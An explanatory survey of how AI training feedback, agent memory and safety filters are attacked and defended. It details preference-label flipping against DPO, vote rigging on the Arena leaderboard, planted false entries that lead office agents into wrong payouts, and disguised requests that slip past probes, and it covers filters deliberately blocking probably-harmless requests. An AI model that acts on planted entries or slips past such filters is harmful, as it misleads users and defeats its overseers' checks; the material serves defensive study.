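Theorists often describe an attacker by a *corruption budget*, C, the largest number of labels the attacker can falsify. They measure the damage as *regret*, the total quality lost over all rounds compared with making the best possible choices from the start.

False labels cause some loss even for the best method. Suppose an attacker replaces the labels in the first 2 × C rounds with coin flips. About half of them, or C labels, will be false, and the system learns nothing from those rounds, so it loses an amount proportional to C.

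Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, proved a limit on how much a well-designed method loses. In each of K rounds the system acts, and a person says whether the result was better than a fixed reference. The attacker sees each honest answer and may reverse it, up to C times in total. The goal is to do well in bad cases, so Ni and Lai score the system by its average over the worst share α of outcomes. With α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and with α = 0.1 only the worst tenth counts. Leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, their September 2026 bound is

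regret ≤ (*d*/κ) × √(K/α) + (*d*/κ) × C/α

The first term is the loss the system incurs while learning from honest feedback. It grows with the square root of K, so the loss per round shrinks as the system gains experience. The second term is the extra loss caused by the false labels. It is proportional to C and does not depend on K.

Both terms contain *d*, the number of features that determine how good a result is, because more features take longer to learn. Both also contain κ, which measures how strongly people's preferences respond to a difference in quality. If people barely notice differences, κ is small and both terms grow.

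The two terms depend differently on α. Going from the average over all outcomes to the average over the worst tenth multiplies the first term by about 3.2 and the second by 10. The second grows faster because false labels can be concentrated on the rare outcomes that determine the worst-tenth average.

Setting *d*, κ and α to 1 shows how the terms compare:

| Rounds | False labels | Honest learning | False labels' cost | Loss per round |
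| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.0011 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.101 |

False feedback becomes negligible over time if the number of lies is fixed, but not if lies remain a fixed share of the feedback. When 10% of labels are false, running a hundred times as many rounds barely reduces the loss per round.

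If the system must also learn how its actions change the situation, the bound gains a term, (H/α) × (SA + S√(AK)), where H is the number of steps per round, S the number of possible situations and A the number of possible actions. This term does not contain C because the attacker in the model can falsify opinions but not the events the system observes.

Ni and Lai's method gives less weight to comparisons unlike those it has already seen:

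weight = min(1, χ/*u*)

Here *u* measures how unfamiliar the comparison is, and χ is a cap chosen in advance. A false label does the most damage where there are few honest ones, and the cap ensures that C false labels can shift the estimate by no more than χ × C. However, the system also learns less from honest users' answers when their requests are unusual.

Ni and Lai tested the method on a toy problem with nine options and 6,000 rounds. With 20 false labels, it had about half the regret of the same method with equal weights (roughly 2,650 versus 5,400). A method that ignored the possibility of attack sometimes had less regret than either, but it was overconfident. With 80 false labels, the true reward fell outside its stated range at some point in every run.

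The developer also has to supply an upper limit on C, but in practice nobody knows the value of C. The guarantee no longer holds if the limit is too low, and the system is needlessly cautious if the limit is too high.

### Choosing which preferences to flip

An attacker who chooses carefully which preference labels to flip needs fewer false labels than one who doesn't. Yang, Xu and Lai studied such attacks on a simplified form of DPO, in which fixed features describe each answer and training learns one weight per feature. Training converges when the gradients from all the preference pairs sum to zero. Flipping a label changes that pair's gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features. This change is the same throughout training, so an attacker can calculate the effect of each flip in advance.

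To make training settle on a chosen target, the flips have to cancel the push that the honest data would exert there. Call the size of that push G. In this model no feature vector is longer than 1, so two answers differ by at most 2 and one flip contributes at most 2 × β. This gives a minimum:

flips needed ≥ G / (2 × β)

With G = 20 and β = 0.1, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. G is the sum of the pushes from all the honest pairs, so it roughly doubles when the dataset doubles, which is consistent with the result of Nika and colleagues.

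The attacker can succeed with the minimum number of flips only if every flip pushes in the right direction. Suppose the total push needed is G = 10 and each flip contributes a push of size 1. Ten flips are enough if the pushes are parallel, but if they are at right angles, it takes at least 100, because 100 such pushes add up to a length of √100 = 10. A dataset with varied comparisons is therefore harder to redirect. Yang, Xu and Lai turn this into a test that can rule out every attack with a given number of flips, though a dataset that fails the test may still be safe.

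They also tried the attack on 50 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit. They picked seven pairs, used the effect of flipping them to define a target, and gave only the target to two search methods. Both methods found those seven pairs. After retraining, the model was about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the target. Because the researchers chose a target that seven flips could reach, the experiment shows that an attacker can find a small set of damaging flips when one exists, but not that seven flips are always enough.

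The same calculation can help a defender. The size of a flip's effect does not depend on which answer the label prefers, so a developer can compute it without knowing which labels are false. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), the defence removes the pairs whose flips would have the largest effect. A gentler version keeps them at a reduced weight. The researchers flipped 48,000 of 160,000 preference pairs, or 30%, and measured how far the trained model ended up from one trained on clean labels, as a KL divergence:

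| Attack | No defence | Reduced weight | Removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flip the pairs with the largest effects | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.018 |
| Flip pairs chosen to reach a target | 0.1296 | 0.1232 | 0.1176 |

All the models in the bottom row also had a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The top row is close to a best case, because the attack concentrated on the kind of pair that the defence removes and the defender knew how many flips to expect. Against the targeted attack, removal reduced the divergence by only 9%. It also discarded 30% of the data, including honest comparisons between very different answers, which tend to be the most useful for training. When the attacker flipped fewer labels, the defences with the penalty sometimes did more harm than the attack. The models were simple and used ready-made text features, so the results are weak evidence of how much protection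 a full language model would get.

### Defences and their cost to honest users

A developer can check ratings at several points before they reach the model, and the earliest is the account. If a service accepts 20 ratings a day from each account, an attacker who needs 20,000 ratings in a week must use 143 accounts, and requiring phone verification makes each account more expensive. But an attacker who needs only 100 ratings, as in the MIT study's news experiment, can submit them from one account in five days. Limits are therefore better at stopping large campaigns than single planted claims. Phone verification also excludes people without a spare phone number, and a limit per internet connection penalises everyone who shares a school or library network.

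The next step is to weight each rater by past reliability. The developer includes some answers whose true outcome is known and counts how often the rater gets them right. If raters make independent mistakes, and are right equally often on good and bad answers, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability *q* is

weight = log(*q* / (1 − *q*))

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets about 0.4, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters. A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero. An attacker can get around this weighting by rating honestly until the account is trusted, then lying only about the target.

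Newcomers lose influence under this scheme because the developer has no record of them. Minorities can lose much more if the developer measures reliability by agreement with the majority. Suppose most raters cannot read Welsh and approve Welsh answers that look fluent but contain mistakes. The few who can read it disagree, so the scheme gives their feedback less weight on the subject they know best.

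The developer then has to combine the ratings. The mean is sensitive to extreme values, while the median, the middle rating when all are in order, is largely unaffected by them. Suppose 90 honest users rate an answer on a scale from 0 to 10, and 30 give it 7, 30 give it 8 and 30 give it 9. Ten attackers then give it 0, so 10% of the ratings are false.

| Ratings | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
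| 90 honest | 8.0 | 8 |
| 90 honest and 10 false | 7.2 | 8 |
| 90 honest and 100 false | 3.8 | 0 |

Whatever the ten attackers do, the median stays between roughly the 44th and 56th percentiles of the honest ratings. Once attackers outnumber honest users, as in the last row, they control the median. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the median is the majority vote. If 48 honest users approve of an answer and 42 do not, ten false thumbs-down from the attackers reverse the result.

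The median also hides the ratings of honest minorities. Suppose 80 people give a set of walking directions an 8, and 20 wheelchair users give it a 1 because the route includes stairs. The median is 8, the same as if the 20 had never answered. The mean is 6.6, which is at least a sign of a problem. A developer can reduce this problem by calculating the median separately for each kind of request or user, but an attacker can more easily outnumber the honest users in a smaller group.

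Trusted raters, such as employees or specialists, can recheck a sample of users' ratings. A random sample often misses a small attack. If 1% of ratings are false, a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none of them. Reviewing sudden bursts of similar ratings on an obscure subject is more efficient, but breaking news produces the same pattern. Trusted raters may also share a blind spot that honest users are trying to correct.

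Finally, the developer can test the updated model on questions held out of training. A general test can miss a planted claim, as it did in the MIT study. It is better to ask the old and new models about the subjects of the recent ratings and have a person check the answers that changed. The main drawback is false alarms. When a law or a medical guideline changes, the first users to report it disagree with the answer key, and an automatic check would reject their correction as an attack.

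### Votes on public leaderboards

Some attackers care more about a product's rank than about what any model learns. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A user submits a prompt, sees two answers without the models' names, and picks the better one. Arena began as a research project at Berkeley in 2023 and was worth $3.1 billion by October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

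The gaps at the top of the rankings are small. In IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) for early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had 1,507 points from 27,189 votes and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505 points from 72,099 votes. A two-point lead means that people should prefer the leader about 50.3% of the time. If all of Claude Fable 5's opponents were equally strong, roughly 160 extra losses would have erased its lead. The lead was already within the margin of error, so the two models were effectively tied even without those losses.

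Hiding the models' names protects the vote only if users cannot guess them. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that a simple classifier could recognise a chosen model from its wording with over 95% accuracy. They then simulated an attack using 1.7 million past votes. The attacker needed 322 to 1,236 false votes to move the chosen model up one place within the top five. ThisAlso required submitting 18,000 to 60,000 prompts, because the model appeared in only a small share of the matches.

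A vote can also help a model that is not in the match, because Arena calculates all the ratings together. If the model just above the target loses to a third model, its lead over the target shrinks. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, with an attacker who knew every model's name. With 20,000 false votes, models rose by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in the target's own matches. Most of these models started far down the table, where smaller changes in rating are enough to gain a place.

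Both teams contacted Arena in 2024, and Huang and colleagues worked with it on countermeasures. At the time of their paper, Arena knew of no real attempts to manipulate the ranking. It already used bot detection and limits on activity, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out automated users. Huang and colleagues calculate the price of an attack as

cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of the classifier

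Without any protection, the attacker's main expense is the classifier, at about $440. If Arena ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would have to prepare each new prompt separately, at about $2.20 each. Moving from second place to first took 45,000 prompts in the simulation, so the total would rise to about $99,000. A company whose sales depend on its rank may still be able to afford that. These measures also affect honest voters, who may behave differently once they have to log in. Huang and colleagues suggest limiting each account to the median user's activity, but this would restrict about half of all honest users.

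They also tested a check for accounts whose votes differ from the usual pattern. At their chosen threshold, it wrongly flags about 1% of ordinary users, and is more likely to flag those with unusual tastes or languages. In matches without the attackers' target, the check caught attackers who voted at random but not those who copied the public ranking. One remedy is to show users slightly altered rankings, which exposes the accounts that copy them. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the leaderboard less accurate for honest readers.

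Min and colleagues found similar limits in two defenses. Suspending accounts that kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack, but an attacker can avoid suspension by varying the votes. When they instead discarded votes for any model whose past results gave it less than a 30% chance of winning, their stronger attacks still gained at least six places. This filter would also distort honest results. If one model beats another 75% of the time, the filter discards the other 25% of votes, and the stronger model appears never to lose.

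## Storing corrections and retrieving them instead of retraining

The false ratings in the previous section did most of their damage by changing a model's weights. A company can instead leave the weights alone, write each correction down, and have the system look it up when a similar question arrives. In the refund example, where the true limit was 14 days, the repair takes five steps:

1. An employee, or the model itself, notes the failure.
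2. That person or model writes an entry, such as "Refunds end 14 days after purchase."
3. A program indexes the entry by computing its *embedding*, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
4. Another customer asks whether three weeks is too late. The program computes the embedding of her question and finds the closest entries.
5. The program adds those entries to the prompt, and the model either follows them or does not.

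How far to trust an entry depends on where it came from. A store of source documents contains texts such as the refund policy itself. A store of past corrections contains what someone concluded from the system's mistakes. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a small store of this second kind, a text file of rules for a model that cleans up speech transcripts. One rule is to write "dollars" after an amount instead of "$" before it. Operators can read and edit the file, and a new rule has to pass a test on separate data before it is added. An agent's memory of its own experience contains the agent's notes on tasks it attempted, and often nobody has checked them.

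### Learning from verdicts and from corrections

*Learning on the Job* tested such a memory on 97 simulated banking requests, each attempted four times. The store started empty, and the agent wrote notes after each conversation. In one condition it learned only whether it had succeeded. After a failure it could then record what to avoid but not what to do, since it did not know the right answer. In the other condition it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. These are the success rates over all four attempts:

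| Model | No memory | Success signal only | Full correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

For Mistral Large, the 95% interval for the gain is 0.8 to 7.2 points with the success signal and 5.7 to 15.7 points with corrections. The agent could search about 700 policy documents even without memory, so these gains are beyond what document search provided. With corrections, Mistral Large also solved 22 of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory, compared with five with the success signal.

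The study does not show how much noise such a memory tolerates, because the researchers explicitly left noise out and every verdict and correction was right. They work for the company that makes the memory system.

In *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how noise affects three methods that turn an agent's experience into stored skills, using two models and six benchmarks. Clean experience raised the average score by 2.6 to 6.5 points. Four kinds of ordinary noise, such as gaps in the logs, left only 25.5% to 42.1% of that gain. About 36% remained when late results could be attached to the wrong attempt, even though this happened to only 15% and 21% of attempts in the two set-ups where they counted.

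On spreadsheet tasks, an agent using one of the methods got worse with more practice when its experience was noisy. It scored 79.6 before any learning, 76.3 after one pass through the training tasks and 73.8 after three. With clean experience, it scored 85.0 after one pass and 90.0 after three. Noise also lowered a stronger model's score, but by less.

Learning from stored corrections can also be slow. In *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a Claude agent with an editable memory failed all ten finance tasks at first and needed a median of 34.5 graded sessions per task to pass them all.

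### The break-even rule

A retrieved entry replaces the answer that the model would have given without it, so it has to be right more often than that answer. Let *r* be the share of queries that retrieve an entry, *q* the share of those entries that lead to the right answer, and *a* the model's unaided accuracy on the same queries. If the model always follows the entry, then

change in accuracy = *r* × (*q* − *a*)

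Consider a model that is right 70% of the time and retrieves a stored correction on 40% of queries. Its accuracy rises by 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 8 percentage points if the corrections are right 90% of the time, and falls by 8 if they are right only 50% of the time.

The figure for *a* has to come from the queries that retrieve an entry. People usually write corrections where the model fails, so the model might be right on only 30% of those queries even if it is right on 70% overall. Entries that are right 50% of the time would then add 8 points.

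A model that sometimes ignores bad entries can also do better. A right entry helps only if the model would have been wrong, and a wrong entry hurts only if it would have been right. If these are independent, and the model follows a share *f* of right entries and *g* of wrong ones,

change in accuracy = *r* × [*q* × *f* × (1 − *a*) − (1 − *q*) × *g* × *a*]

If half of the stored corrections are right, a model that follows 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones gains 2.6 points instead of losing 8.

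*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) measured separately how often retrieval fixed wrong answers and how often it spoiled right ones. Qwen2.5-7B answered 18.5% of the questions correctly without retrieval. Adding retrieved passages fixed 8.0% of the answers it had got wrong but spoiled 51.2% of those it had got right, so accuracy fell by 3.0 points (0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = −3.0). Passages that were certain to contain the answer raised accuracy by only 4.2 points. This is a small, old model, and stronger ones make better use of what they retrieve. But any developer can make the same two counts, which reveal spoiled answers that a single average would hide.

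Instructions can force a model to follow its stored entries. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the retrieved text. The model was about six points less accurate with retrieval than without it, though the test without retrieval necessarily used a different instruction. For example, it could name Colin Kaepernick's football team without retrieval, but replied that it lacked information when the search missed the relevant text.

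### How entries go wrong

| Failure | Example in the refund store | Main check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong match | A question about exchanges retrieves the refund rule | State in the entry when it applies |
| Stale entry | The limit is now 30 days | Expiry date, or overwriting |
| Conflicting entries | One entry gives 14 days and another 30 | Compare sources and dates before building the prompt |
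| The model's own mistake | The assistant saves its wrong "yes" as a success | Review before writing |
| Planted entry | An email gives a false account for refunds | Provenance, a record of where the entry came from |

Similarity search finds entries on the same topic, but they may not apply to the situation at hand. *Learning on the Job* therefore had its agent write each rule as "WHEN this situation, THEN this action" and include whatever the customer did that set the case apart from similar ones. If two similar situations needed different actions, the agent covered both in one rule with two branches.

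The search can also fail to find anything useful. In *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), an agent with limited memory failed on 63.7% of queries, and in about five of every six failures the model never received the fact it needed.

### Old entries beside new ones

Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, tested 468 facts that had changed over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. With every version in the store, similarity search put an outdated one first 53% of the time, because old and new versions match the question about equally well. Murshed then had Qwen2.5-14B answer from the top five entries:

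| Method | Current version ranked first | Right answers, no dates shown | Right answers, dates shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity search | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Newest of the top matches first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
| Overwriting old versions | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

Putting the newest match first doubled the share of correct first results but made the answers 22.9 points worse, because the old versions were still in the prompt. When Murshed reversed the order of the entries, the loss became a 13.9-point gain. A second model, GLM-4.6, gained 6.6 points with the original order. A developer who checks only the first result would miss these changes in answer quality.

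Overwriting works only if the program identifies two entries as being about the same fact. When later entries used short forms such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", a program that matched only exact full names ranked the current version first just 16.9% of the time. Looser name matching, applied to both the entries and the question, raised this to 83.1%. Graphiti, a commercial memory product, marked most outdated entries as invalid, but its default search did not use those marks.

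Showing dates takes less work than overwriting, but the dates have to be right. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave Qwen3 models the current value along with an outdated note. The 8-billion-parameter model ignored the note when nothing made it look current, but followed it every time in the hardest version of the test, where the note appeared to be newer. Dating the note one day later than the current value was enough to cause most of the effect, which was stronger in the larger models. All four model sizes were almost perfect when a program settled the conflict before building the prompt. Entries should therefore record when the fact was true, because copying an old entry changes the date it was saved.

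In *STALE* (2026), models that recognized a memory was outdated did not always act on the new information, which is another reason to settle conflicts early.

If nobody records a change, no conflict appears to show that a stored correction is out of date, as with the unannounced database changes in *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026). Expiry dates help by forcing someone to recheck an entry, but they also delete facts that are still true. An entry about a promotion might need to expire after a week, and one about a refund policy after a year.

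### The model's own mistakes

When a new task resembles a stored one, agents tend to copy the stored answer, mistakes included. If the agent then saves the result, there are two wrong entries. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, compared rules for what to save. Most of their experiments, including these, used GPT-4o-mini:

| What the agent adds to its first examples | Health-record questions | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
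| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that the true outcome confirms | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving every entry gave worse results than saving none. Having a model review what to save helped greatly with health records but hurt in driving, so a weak reviewer can be worse than saving nothing. Removing entries with a poor track record also requires a good checker. On network attacks, removing them raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when the track record came from true outcomes, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when the track record came from a model.

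Deleting a faulty rule may not end its influence. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle in which the rule shapes an agent's actions, the agent records them, and a model later infers the same rule from the records. Their alternative keeps the records and outcomes, writes new advice for each task, and discards the advice afterward. Discarding the advice did better than saving it in all four comparisons. The gap was widest for Llama-4-Scout on simulated household tasks (54.7% when discarding, 26.7% when saving) and narrowest for Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same tasks (96.0% and 92.7%). The records can still pass on a mistake, and the evidence that old faulty rules produced new ones is only correlational.

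The agent in *Learning on the Job* kept its rules and still improved. One likely reason is that, after a failure, it had to copy the correct actions word for word instead of inferring them.

### Planted entries

An attacker can corrupt the store without having access to it if the agent takes notes on emails or web pages. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to save and retrieve notes more readily were easier to exploit.

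Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added plainly worded false statements to a memory benchmark, such as that a user had 15 playlists when the true number was 20. These statements were 1.2% of the memory store and cut accuracy from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test rejected none of the 360 false entries, because nothing about them was suspicious except that they were untrue. Agreement between entries is useful evidence only when they come from separate sources. Here, three false entries for each question repeated the same value, so a check that counted agreeing entries would have favoured it.

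A system can use an entry's provenance without anyone knowing whether the entry is true, but provenance is hard to use well in a ranking. Karunanidhi's own product added a bonus for trusted sources to each entry's similarity score. At the original setting, the bonus could make up for a similarity gap of at most 0.175, while the false entries gained 0.32 by being worded like the expected questions, so the defence had no measurable effect. In a test where most outside entries were harmless, a larger bonus raised accuracy from 32% to 70%. But when the correct evidence also came from outside, the bonus excluded it and accuracy fell to 4%.

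A system can instead let outside entries into the prompt but restrict which actions they can trigger. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) gave six models simulated office work, with 150 planted items per model, such as false payout accounts. The table shows how often a planted item later caused a wrong action. The last column shows the results when the software blocked any action that relied on an untrusted entry until the user confirmed it.

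| Model | No defence | Model sees source labels | Software enforces the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The remaining 5% came from a simulated user who approved one in ten bad requests. The figure rose to 15% when the user approved half of them. The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

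Even when nobody was attacking, enforcement lowered the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user, from between 89% and 100% to 86% for every model. A supplier's genuine new bank account, for example, needed one confirmation before the agent could use it freely. Untrusted entries also expired after 20 sessions, which removed genuine facts along with planted ones.

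Labels without enforcement lowered some models' scores even more, by up to 30 points. The system merged users' own statements with outside notes, and the merged entry took the lower trust level and the earlier expiry date. Models then requested details that users had already given. Systems therefore need to preserve provenance when they merge and summarize entries. Without it, a developer who discovers a malicious document cannot find the entries that came from it.

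### Compared with retraining

A developer can read a stored correction, see which answers used it, and delete it without undoing the others. Stored corrections also remain useful when the model changes. In *Learning on the Job*, Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time using notes that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote, up from 6.4% without memory. Sonnet's success rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% using Mistral's notes.

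But a stored correction helps only when it is retrieved, and it does little for problems it does not cover. When the agents in that study first attempted the later tasks, the store already contained lessons from most of the others, yet their success on first attempts was about the same as without memory. The researchers think this is because each task depended on its own rule. The effects of retraining can spread further. For example, models that learned from correctly labelled maths questions also improved on mislabelled ones.

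This narrowness also limits the damage from a mistake. A wrong refund entry affects only the questions that retrieve it, whereas a few bad lessons in one night's training ruined some of Kongsilp's shopping models. If many entries correct variations of one mistake, retraining on them may also fix cases that nobody has written down. The developer should check those entries before retraining, because deleting one later will not remove what the model learned from it.

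## Filters that block bad inputs and outputs

Unlike a stored correction, a guardrail works from outside the model and does not depend on the model following it. The software that stopped Motwani's office agents from acting on untrusted entries was a simple guardrail that applied a fixed rule.

Many guardrails are classifiers that score how likely an input, an output or a proposed action is to be harmful. Anything that scores below a threshold passes. Above it, the system can block the text, rewrite it, or escalate it to a person or a better classifier. The refund company could hold back an answer that promises money, delete the promise, or ask an employee. When filters flag a request to Claude Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead, as Anthropic explained at the launch in June 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists cybersecurity and biology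 safeguards on the newest Fable model too.

Filter researchers count a flag as the positive result, so their "false positive" is a harmless request that the filter flags. In the first section, the term meant a bad output that the checker accepts. To avoid confusion, this section uses three other terms. The *catch rate* is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags, the *miss rate* is the share of harmful requests it lets through, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless requests it flags.

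### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful. A filter catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

harmful requests flagged = 0.99 × 100 = 99

harmless requests flagged = 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000

The filter produces about 5,100 flags, and only 1.9% of them are correct. Yet its J is 0.99 − 0.005 = 0.985, close to a perfect 1. The share of correct flags is low because harmful requests are rare, and J does not depend on how common they are.

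Reviewers who spend three minutes on each flag need 255 hours to find the 99 harmful requests. If they judge 95% of the harmful requests and 95% of the harmless ones correctly, they will label 94 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones as harmful, so only 27% of the requests they label harmful will be. A second review of those requests would raise the share to 88%, provided the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's.

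If a developer retrains the filter on its own flags and treats each one as an example of harm, 98% of that training data will be mislabelled. The errors are also systematic, because they are all harmless requests that the filter classified as harmful. Retraining would reinforce the filter's tendency to flag such requests.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful requests through. The table starts from the filter above and assumes that scores for harmful and harmless requests are each normally distributed, with the same spread.

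| False-alarm rate | Catch rate | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99.5% | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 99% | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 96.5% | 1,000 | 8.8% |
| 0.01% | 88% | 100 | 47% |

Going from the second row to the last avoids 4,900 false alarms but means missing 11 more harmful requests. That is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 450 times as bad as a false alarm.

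Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe filters that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, in which the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as the miss rate. Because ordinary requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, a single miss can still count for much more than a single false alarm. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate affects about 10,000 times as many requests as a one-point rise in the miss rate, so each miss counts about 1,000 times as much as each false alarm.

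Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, the filters triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. A false alarm does less harm when the flagged request is sent to a weaker model instead of being refused, which is a reason to accept more false alarms.

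### Error rates and computing cost

A filter that is itself a large language model is expensive to run on every request. A *probe* is much cheaper. It is a small classifier that reads the numbers the protected model already computes while processing the request. Kramár and colleagues compared their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a filter:

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
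| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Misses on plainly worded attack requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses on deliberately disguised requests | 20.7% | 42.5% |

People with legitimate security questions face about ten times as many false alarms from the probe as other users do, a difference that a single overall false-alarm rate would hide. Request length can matter even more. One probe design raised false alarms on 1.1% of ordinary short requests and 82% of very long ones.

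Developers can combine the two kinds of filter. Google's version uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends other cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a lower weighted error, although the margins of error overlapped.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a similar system at Anthropic. A probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. A weighted average of the two scores then determines whether the exchange is blocked. The probe can raise many false alarms because each one only triggers a second check. But a harmful request that the probe passes never reaches the classifier, so the system can catch only what the probe flags. Averaging helps because the probe's scores are less correlated with the classifier's than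 two ordinary classifiers' scores are with each other.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, partly by paying testers to break them:

| System | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused | Serious failures per million test queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
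| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The last system clearly saves compute, using about a fortieth as much as the single classifier, but the ranking in the last column is much less certain. The 5.1 comes from one failure in 198,000 queries, and its 95% interval, from about 0.1 to 28, contains all the other figures in that column.

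The paper also compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the approach. This comparison exaggerates the improvement because the older figure is the increase in refusals among 5,000 sampled conversations (about 19 conversations), while the newer one is the share of queries refused. In the newer paper's own comparison, refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.050%. Even at 0.05%, a million requests produce 500 refusals. If only 100 of the million are harmful, at most a fifth of those refusals can be correct.

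### Calibrated scores

If a filter's score is a calibrated probability of harm, the threshold follows from the costs of the two mistakes:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should flag anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

Many filters' scores cannot support fine distinctions. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a filter that gives only a verdict with one that reasons first. The verdict-only filter's confidence differed from its accuracy by 4.3% on average, and adjusting a single temperature parameter cut that gap to 1.5%. The reasoning filter put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold. With false alarms limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its catch rate.

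In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate filters, but their confidence was less reliable than that of LLaDA-Guard, whose average gap was 8.75%.

A filter calibrated on a test set also becomes miscalibrated when harmful requests are rarer in live use. Suppose half of the test requests are harmful, and of those scored at 90%, nine are harmful for every one that is harmless. If only one live request in 10,000 is harmful, and the scores within each group are distributed as they were in the test, those 9-to-1 odds shrink by a factor of 9,999. A request scored at 90% then has a 0.09% chance of being harmful.

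### The misses that nobody reviews

People usually review what a filter flags, because the flags are already in a queue. A harmful request that passes produces no flag and often no complaint, since the person who sent it got what they wanted. Lenders have the opposite problem, because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

Suppose a filter catches 60 of 100 harmful requests. Reviewers read every flagged request and find those 60, and outsiders report two of the 40 it missed. The company then knows of 62 harmful requests, so the miss rate appears to be 3% (2 of 62) when it is really 40%. Retraining on the 62 known cases would do little to help the filter catch requests like the other 38.

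Such a miss rate is plausible. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran three open filters on 13 test sets. On average, the filters missed 46% to 59% of the cases they should have flagged, but wrongly flagged only 6% to 10% of the others. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the filter that reads a written policy, missed 49%. Many of the test sets consist of attacks, so the rates in live use could be quite different.

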